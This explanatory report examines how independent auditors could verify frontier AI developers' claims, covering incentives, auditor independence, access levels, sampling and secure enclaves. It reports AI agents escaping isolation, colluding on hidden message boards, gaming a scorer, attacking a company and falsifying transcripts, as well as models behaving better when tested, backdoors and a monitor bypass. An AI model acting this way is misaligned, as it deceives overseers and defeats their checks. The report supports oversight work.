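Suppose the developer gains $10 million by hiding a failed test, the penalty is $50 million, and an auditor would detect the failure 40% of the time. Each audit then costs a dishonest developer $20 million on average, so audits have to happen at least half the time to deter hiding the test. If the developer also has to give back the $10 million when caught, auditing 42% of the time is enough.

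Frequent audits cannot make up for poor detection. If the auditor sees only what the developer chooses to show and detects the failure 10% of the time, a developer that is certain to be audited still loses only $5 million on average by hiding it, so hiding remains profitable. The penalty would have to rise to $100 million to change that. Better access to records increases the chance of detection, d, which raises the penalty a developer can expect even in years when the auditor finds nothing.

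The probability of an audit also has to hold in the year of the failed test, and only an audit right can ensure that.

The penalty may be a fine, damages or lost customers, but somebody has to impose it. Suppose a finding has only a 50% chance of getting into a report that anyone outside the company reads, and a regulator or customer who reads it has only a 50% chance of acting. The expected penalty in the example then falls from $20 million per audit to $5 million, and hiding becomes profitable again. Weak reporting can therefore undo the deterrent effect of a good investigation.

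Penalties for hiding information also work only when the developer has that information. They could not have made OpenAI disclose the Medicare intrusion before anyone there had read the logs. Liability for failing to look might have led the company to read them sooner.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The deterrence condition depends on auditors reporting what they find. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason not to, since a company that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next. The best test of this problem is a two-year experiment on industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state regulator and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In every market they knew of, the audited party directly hires the auditor.

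Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire a certified auditor to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

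The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the existing system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
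- Engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more: 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half, and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare false reporting in the two groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings.

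The new system cut that to about 5%, a fall of about 80%. Better auditors cannot explain the result, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned them. Some false reporting persisted under the new system, where 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

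Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it was concentrated among the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings at plants under the old system enlarged the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings shrank the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

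The deterrence condition explains this pattern well. The regulator's harshest measures were closure notices and cutting off a plant's electricity or water. It used them in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits made detection more likely at every plant, but a plant slightly over the limit was still unlikely to face a harsh penalty. More truthful audits of AI developers may likewise change the behaviour only of those whose findings are bad enough to trigger a serious response.

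Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the central fund, the higher flat fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately and thought some would fail alone. An auditor who received a higher fee but was never checked could keep the money without reporting more accurately. An auditor who was checked but still had to find clients would gain from a reputation for leniency. The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is separate evidence on its effect, but that evidence is weaker. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but no comparison group had the other features without the bonus that year, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

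### Who could pay an AI auditor

AI assessors face the same conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many of them are small organisations that could be badly hurt by losing one developer's contracts. Staff who came from a developer may still own its shares, and others may hope to work there later. The best-known warning is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Charitable donations have paid for some AI assessment, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable to rely on.

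Under one proposal, developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit organisation, which would choose and pay the assessors. At 2025 spending levels, a contribution of 0.05% of a company's investment in general-purpose AI would have been $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest developers, roughly what a large US company pays its financial auditors. The fund would also rotate the assessors working with each company.

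This would reproduce how the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors and paid them centrally, but not its repeat measurements. The nearest equivalent to those measurements for AI is a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

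Repeating an AI audit would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. The colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and any competent laboratory could have taken the readings. But two AI assessors may reasonably choose different tests, and the developer may have changed the model between their visits. Repeat checks would work best on narrow facts, such as whether a list of test runs is complete.

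Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and an auditor could learn what it needed about a dye works in a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest heavily in understanding a client, as in financial auditing and surely also in auditing a frontier AI developer. A longer assignment gives the auditor more time to investigate, but also to grow close to the company.

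A regulator also backed the Gujarat reforms. It could require plants to accept their assigned auditors, and it received the reports directly. Developers would join Koivula and Tlaie's fund voluntarily, so one that disliked its assessor's findings could stop contributing unless a law or its customers' contracts obliged it to stay.

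## What an auditor has to see

An auditor's chance of detecting a false claim depends largely on what it can look at, and different claims call for different evidence. An auditor who can only test the model can learn something about what the model can do and how well its filters work, but almost nothing about the company's conduct.

### Testing a model from outside

Anyone with an account can test claims about a public product. If a developer says its chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas and the chatbot explains it, the claim is false. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the user can't tell whether the model couldn't produce the instructions or a filter blocked them. Users also can't test a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. Limits on requests may leave them with too few results for firm conclusions.

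Black-box access to an unreleased model solves some of these problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access that can include versions of the model from different points in training, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a switch to turn off the filters. Suppose an auditor sends 200 dangerous requests and gets 150 useful answers with the filters off and three with them on. The filters have stopped 98% of the useful answers, and the auditor also has some idea of what the model could do if they failed.

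A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one because an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible requests, and someone with better prompts might get an answer that the auditor did not. The auditor also can't tell from outside whether the version it tested is the one the developer will release. Brundage and colleagues note that developers keep many versions at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A small change after the audit, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can also alter the risk. A correct finding about one version may therefore mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company.

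Access to unreleased models lets outsiders study risks that customers never encounter. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any human knowing.

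Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor who can read the raw reasoning can test a claim that a model failed a task because it lacked the ability. The reasoning may show that the model worked out the answer and then withheld it. But written reasoning does not always fully account for a model's answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it does not rule out other reasons for the model's behavior.

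All of this takes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. However, over a 20-day evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

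### Looking inside the model

The case against relying on black-box tests goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and contributed to the paper, summarised its argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). According to the summary, watching a model's behaviour rarely gives an auditor a general understanding of it, the results can be unreliable, and finding a failure this way gives the developer little help in fixing it.

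Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is four words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 quadrillion possible phrases, and a tester who never enters the right one will see only normal behavior.

Partial access to a model's internals, often called grey-box access, makes some searches much shorter. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it, while one who can see the probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood directly by multiplying those of its tokens. This calculation covers only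 one exact wording, and a dangerous answer may have thousands. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the auditor chooses. If a developer claims that its model has no knowledge of nerve agents, but a little fine-tuning makes it produce detailed recipes, the knowledge was probably already in the model.

White-box access also lets an auditor see the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs or internal changes that cause a failure, instead of guessing, and can check activations for signs that the model is acting deceptively. The auditor can then examine whether the model does the right thing for the right reason, which behaviour alone cannot establish. But researchers understand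 only part of what goes on inside these models, so an auditor who finds no dangerous mechanism has not proved there isn't one.

Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not piloted it on a closed commercial model as of January 2026. Its value for frontier audits is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from open-weight models, and developers worried about theft have so far had little evidence from their own models to weigh against that risk.

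### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use because it detects the test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but detects 90% of an auditor's tests and behaves well in all of those. The auditor will measure a rate of 0.1%, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 tests will fall from 95% to 26%.

Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests might have partly reflected its awareness that it was being tested. In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used for commercial models makes them more inclined to do whatever they believe a grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour in frontier models has been falling, and this finding makes it harder to know how much of the fall is genuine.

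The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide more direct evidence that models adapt to how they expect to be graded. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts. Many of them worked hard to make those records of their actions look legitimate. However, the agents also attacked a real company while knowing that the exercise was graded, so awareness of a test does not always make a model behave well.

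None of this evidence measures how often the newest models recognise a test, so an auditor cannot correct its results by a known amount. The auditor can check the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, or use white-box methods to look for abilities the model is hiding. It can also read records of the model's ordinary work, which was not a test.

### Records, documents and staff

An auditor with access to the training data can test a developer's claim that it left out a particular book or removed instructions for making weapons, and can check whether the data included test questions. But the auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether the developer has handed over everything it used. Developers have given outside evaluators very little access to training data. The least revealing level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes items such as lists of excluded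 topics and sources, and no frontier developer appears to have gone beyond that level.

Logs of training runs, tests and agent activity are the best evidence for claims about what happened and when. An auditor can check whether a developer ran a safety test before release, how many times it ran the test, and whether an agent accessed anything it should not have. Logs can also expose gaps in the developer's account. If a company's chips were busy for 10 million hours and the work it has disclosed accounts for only seven million, the auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other three million. But logs do not show why people made a decision, and an auditor may not be able to tell when a log is missing.

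An auditor needs documents such as release checklists, incident reports and minutes of the meeting that approved a model. With these, the auditor can test a claim that senior staff saw the bad results before release, and can check whether a published argument depends on something the public cannot read. In early 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the February version. METR received a revised version on 3 March and promised to update its opinion if the public text came out materially different. A review like this can find weak reasoning, but the reviewer still has to take many of the underlying facts on trust.

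An assurance written for the auditor is the weakest kind of document. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but METR could not check this because it did not have those results.

Interviews with staff help an auditor find out whether people follow the written procedures. An engineer may mention that a monitoring system has been down for a month or that nobody reads its alerts, and the auditor can then ask for the records. Staff can be mistaken, loyal to the company or afraid for their jobs, so what they say is more useful as a lead than as proof.

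An embedded assessment combines these sources. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, and argues that this access makes unexpected findings easier to follow up. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found previously unknown weaknesses that outside testing would probably have missed.

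### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a given combination of access, time and methods can justify.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
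| AAL-2 | Several months; grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | The developer's reported tests are genuine, and it followed its procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | There were no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
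| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

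At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the developer's statements at face value, while at AAL-2 it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It might rerun some of the developer's tests to check the results, and compare the statistical patterns in the audited model's output with those of the public product to confirm that they are the same model. This makes AAL-2 the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch a developer publishing only its best test results.

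Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. At both levels, the auditor must account for how a company uses its computing power, which is technically hard to do well, and must have records that the company could not alter without leaving evidence. The tools are immature. One system that lets outsiders run tests without exposing either side's secrets has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would also require ways to verify the chips, including taking some apart to look for tampering.

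The obstacles are also organisational. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors who can commit for years, money from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. AAL-4 would probably need governments to take part. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

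### Why the auditor must draw its own sample

An AAL-2 auditor reads only some of a developer's records and assumes the rest are similar. That assumption is reasonable only if the auditor chooses which records to read.

Suppose a developer has a million agent transcripts and 0.1% of them contain a serious failure. If the auditor picks n transcripts at random, the probability that at least one contains a failure is approximately

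1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If 0.1% of a million transcripts contain a failure, an auditor that reads 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and reading 3,000 raises that chance to 95%. An auditor that reads 3,000 and finds no failures can therefore be fairly confident that they occur in less than about 0.1% of transcripts, although there could still be hundreds among the million. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure it reads. If it overlooks half of them, its chance of finding any in 3,000 transcripts falls to 78%, and it needs to read about 6,000 to get back to 95%.

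Suppose the developer supplies the transcripts after removing any that its own monitoring flagged. If the monitoring caught every serious failure, the auditor could read 100,000 transcripts without finding one. An honest developer could also leave out failures, because an employee who picks transcripts with a keyword search will miss any failure that nobody thought to search for.

To avoid this, the auditor needs a full list of transcripts to sample from at random and an independent way to check that the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs as one of the safeguards against selective disclosure at the highest levels of assurance. They also say that an auditor should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. In the disclosure models, customers draw the same conclusion from a company's silence, but an auditor is better placed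 to do so because it knows what it asked for.

Random sampling is good for estimating how often something goes wrong but very poor at finding a single serious incident. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing billions of runs. If only one run in a billion had been like it, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 0.0003% chance of including one. An auditor looking for rare incidents has to search the entire collection, using its own search terms.

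### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good case for judging how much access an auditor needs. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for one another and began cooperating to cheat on the test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices.

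They had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI initially gave them about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full message board of 1.2 million entries. Their first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen everything relevant. OpenAI said collecting it would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the existing transcripts. The second visit, on 5 and 6 August, therefore relied on those transcripts.

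During that visit, Wijk and colleagues used the message board to check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could find the agent that wrote the message in the transcripts for only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Its staff had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and those searches missed most of the activity.

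OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. When they repeated the check, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and probably identified the agent behind six more. They learned only on this third visit, from the fuller transcripts, that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

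The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning showed that they often knew they were going beyond their task, which a log of their actions could not have proved. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. An auditor therefore cannot assume that logs are accurate just because the developer has not altered them.

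By the end, the investigators still could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. They also still had to request data rather than retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. However, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had put the data together.

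Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators checked what they could by hand and said that other errors probably remained. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but were not confident that they would have detected it.

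Six days is short even for an AAL-1 audit, though the raw transcripts and interviews are closer to what an AAL-2 auditor would get. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months. The agreed scope at OpenAI excluded both questions, along with the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

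OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used, and technical details such as how often the agents' working environments reset. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report had over 100, and they paraphrased some of the others in the public version. The investigators stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this and have to trust the investigators, though that still gives them a source other than OpenAI.

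The investigators also acknowledged in a footnote that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims, but readers cannot tell which passages this concern changed. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The pressure came from OpenAI's freedom to refuse the next investigation, so paying auditors from a central fund would not have removed it.

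## Why developers withhold information, and how far the reasons hold

OpenAI restricted what the Hugging Face investigators could examine and what they could publish. Developers can defend such restrictions by citing trade secrets, security, lawsuits, cost and competition. All five involve real risks, but a reason that justifies keeping something out of a public report may not justify keeping it from an auditor.

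### Trade secrets

If a developer spends $100 million on 20 equally expensive training experiments and only one works, a rival that learns which one can get the same result for $5 million. The secret may fit in a single sentence, so an auditor could reveal it without copying a file. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on embedded assessments, add that auditors working on site may overhear conversations, see unrelated systems, or hear things from staff that the staff would never put in writing. An auditor who visits several developers could also accidentally reveal a secret, since asking one company whether it has tried something may reveal what another is doing.

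The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recommends in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights.

The facts that reveal a model's risks can also reveal how the developer built it. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) made the company's monitoring system misclassify traffic from internal agents, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor who had received only a summary of the monitoring system would probably have missed it.

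The conflict is sharpest over training. To establish whether training taught a model to cheat on tests, an auditor needs to know which tasks the developer used and what it rewarded, and a rival would want the same information. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, rates how much each kind of access could help someone steal or misuse a closed model. For the risk that someone could rebuild the model's abilities, it gives a high rating to training data and methods, calling the methods "the blueprint", and only a medium rating to reading the model's internals.

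Outsiders also have trouble checking whether information is a valuable secret. An auditor would have to see it to judge, and anyone checking the auditor's judgement would have to see it too.

There is little public evidence of auditors leaking secrets. Hurel and colleagues' main example of stolen methods is the case of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with taking trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. Charnock and colleagues argue that auditors under strict restrictions could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to go straight to a rival. That may be true of each auditor, but auditors add to the number of people with access, so the total risk still rises.

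### Stolen weights and dangerous findings

Stolen weights could do more immediate damage than a leaked method, because the thief would have a working model and could train away its safeguards. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers full access to the underlying files of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Of the cases Hurel and colleagues describe, this is the closest to a leak through an auditor.

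Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers, and Google supported the project. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They see theft and accidental leaks as the main dangers of permission to read the internals. They also give ordinary prompting a high risk rating because someone could find a way around the safeguards, even though developers sell that access to the public. They call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

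The other dangers get worse when login details are stolen or accounts stay active after the work is over. Both problems have fairly cheap remedies, such as hardware security keys and passwords that expire automatically.

Security is a stronger argument against remote access than against audits in general. An auditor testing from its own office may need credentials that work over the internet, and its network may be easier to break into than the developer's. An auditor working on the developer's premises can use the developer's machines, so the weights never have to leave. Security is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing to hand over a copy of the weights, but it doesn't explain refusing to let anyone examine them on site.

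Auditors' findings can also be dangerous. An attacker could use a reliable way to get nerve-agent recipes past a filter, or a setting that hides AI agents from a monitor, until the developer fixes the flaw. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours, and agreed procedures for telling others. Until the flaw is fixed, the auditor can usually say publicly that it exists and is serious without explaining how to exploit it. The agreement needs a deadline for publishing further details, because otherwise a developer could keep them secret by never fixing the flaw.

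### Protections from other industries

Inspectors in other industries routinely see confidential information. The table shows arrangements that Charnock and colleagues describe and the drawbacks each would have for an AI auditor.

| Protection | Where it exists | Cost to an AI auditor |
|---|---|---|
| A lockable room with supplied workstations and read-only access to systems | European Central Bank inspections of banks | Cannot change a setting to see what happens; may lack its usual tools |
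| Access only to agreed "strategic points", with escorts allowed | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of declared nuclear facilities | Never sees undeclared work; staff may not speak freely in front of an escort |
| Review on the owner's secured computers, with no copies removed and every inspection logged | Source code in US patent lawsuits | Cannot recheck evidence later; the log may show the company what the auditor suspects |
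| Surrender of personal devices | US facilities for classified intelligence | Has to work on equipment that the company may be able to monitor |
| Consent to each inspector | IAEA inspections, partly to protect industrial secrets | The developer can turn away its toughest critics |
| A cooling-off period before taking certain jobs | Certain senior US bank examiners, for one year | Fewer experts will want the work |
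| Checks on material before it leaves | Research centres that hold sensitive health data | The company may see the auditor's notes first and can delay them |

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Escorts can wait outside during interviews, and a neutral third party, rather than the developer, can check notes for trade secrets. Someone both sides trust could keep a sealed copy of the evidence, to be checked if the developer disputes a finding.

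The cooling-off rule stops senior US bank examiners from taking paid work at banks they have examined, which protects their independence more than the banks' secrets. To protect a developer's secrets, the rule would have to stop auditors from joining that developer's rivals. An auditor subject to both restrictions could not work for any frontier developer for a year, and would probably expect to be compensated for that.

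Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors also have a right to audit under law or treaty. A bank can insist on a lockable room, but it still has to let the examiners in.

### Running a test in a sealed computer

Some tests do not require either side to see the other's secrets. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how to use one for an audit:

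1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The developer or the auditor rents a machine with such a chip and starts the enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory.
3. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The enclave produces a signed list of these fingerprints, called an attestation.
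4. The developer and the auditor each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. If any differ, they send nothing.
5. The developer uploads its model and the auditor uploads its questions. Each can hide parts of its own code from the other, as long as an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data out.
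6. Once both approve the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it. They then shut it down.

This protects the auditor as well as the developer, because test questions that a developer sees can end up in a later model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

Anthropic's small trial with the UK AI Security Institute, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used a public model as a stand-in. The first test on a company's real secrets came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that outside evaluators had begun testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial Google model, without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. AVERI, an AI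 auditing institute, used unpublished questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on topics such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own questions about harmful content.

The pilot did not fully meet the conditions in the steps above. Part of Google's code relied on proprietary operations that outsiders could not inspect or put on the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An evaluator that wanted to hide its questions from Google therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge all of these limitations and plan to revisit them.

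Scale is another obstacle. The pilot used one graphics processor, while the largest models need many machines. Anthropic also notes that not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection yet. Encryption slowed the computing by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

A larger problem for auditors is that the enclave cannot verify that the developer uploaded the right model. The attestation shows which software ran, but the published procedure has no step for comparing the uploaded weights with those that customers use. If a developer uploaded an especially well-behaved version, the test would run correctly but produce a misleading score. An AAL-2 auditor might compare the model's answers with the public product's, but this would expose some of the test questions and would not work for a model with no public version. In its call for information,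 *Secure AI infrastructure*, the UK government asks for ways to confirm that a system is running exactly the approved weights.

### Proving that a computation took place

Cryptography can also tie a result to a particular model. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them but commits the developer to that exact version. The auditor then supplies a question, and the developer returns the model's answer and a mathematical proof that the answer came from weights matching the hash. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer changed even one weight, it could not practically produce a valid proof.

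Unlike an enclave, this kind of proof does not rely on a chip manufacturer keeping its keys safe. But producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it is impractical for long tests of very large models. The developer also sees the question unless the auditor uses further protections.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would verify computations directly. The hardware could show that a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details, or that a developer ran certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. It is still a design, although researchers have prototyped private testing with existing chips.

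A valid proof can still be about the wrong model. A developer could prove that its cautious model, A, refused 99% of dangerous requests while selling a less cautious one, B, and customers would learn nothing about B from the proof. To prevent this, someone has to confirm that the published hash belongs to the model in use, and confirm it again after every update. Proofs do not prevent selective disclosure either, because the developer could submit only its best results.

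These methods suit narrow, repeatable questions. An enclave could count how many of 10,000 agent logs contain a certain command without showing the auditor any of them, but it could not establish that the developer had supplied all the logs. Auditors would still have to work on site to interview engineers and notice problems that nobody thought to test for, although enclaves and proofs could save them from having to hold copies of weights.

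### Records that a court can demand

An auditor's report may become evidence against the developer that allowed the audit. The standard cautionary example is Capital One, a US bank that discovered in July 2019 that an intruder had reached personal information on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm it first hired in 2015, to investigate such incidents, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers engaged Mandiant to investigate and send them its report.

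Customers sued and asked for the report. Capital One refused, citing the work-product rule, which lets parties withhold documents prepared because of a lawsuit. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand the report over in May 2020, and a district judge upheld the order in June, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). The judges accepted that a lawsuit had been likely, but Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without one, and it could not. The bank's lawyers had asked Mandiant for the same services it was already under contract to provide, and the bank had originally paid for them from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report had also gone to about 50 employees outside the legal department, the board, the outside accountants and,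 according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, four regulators.

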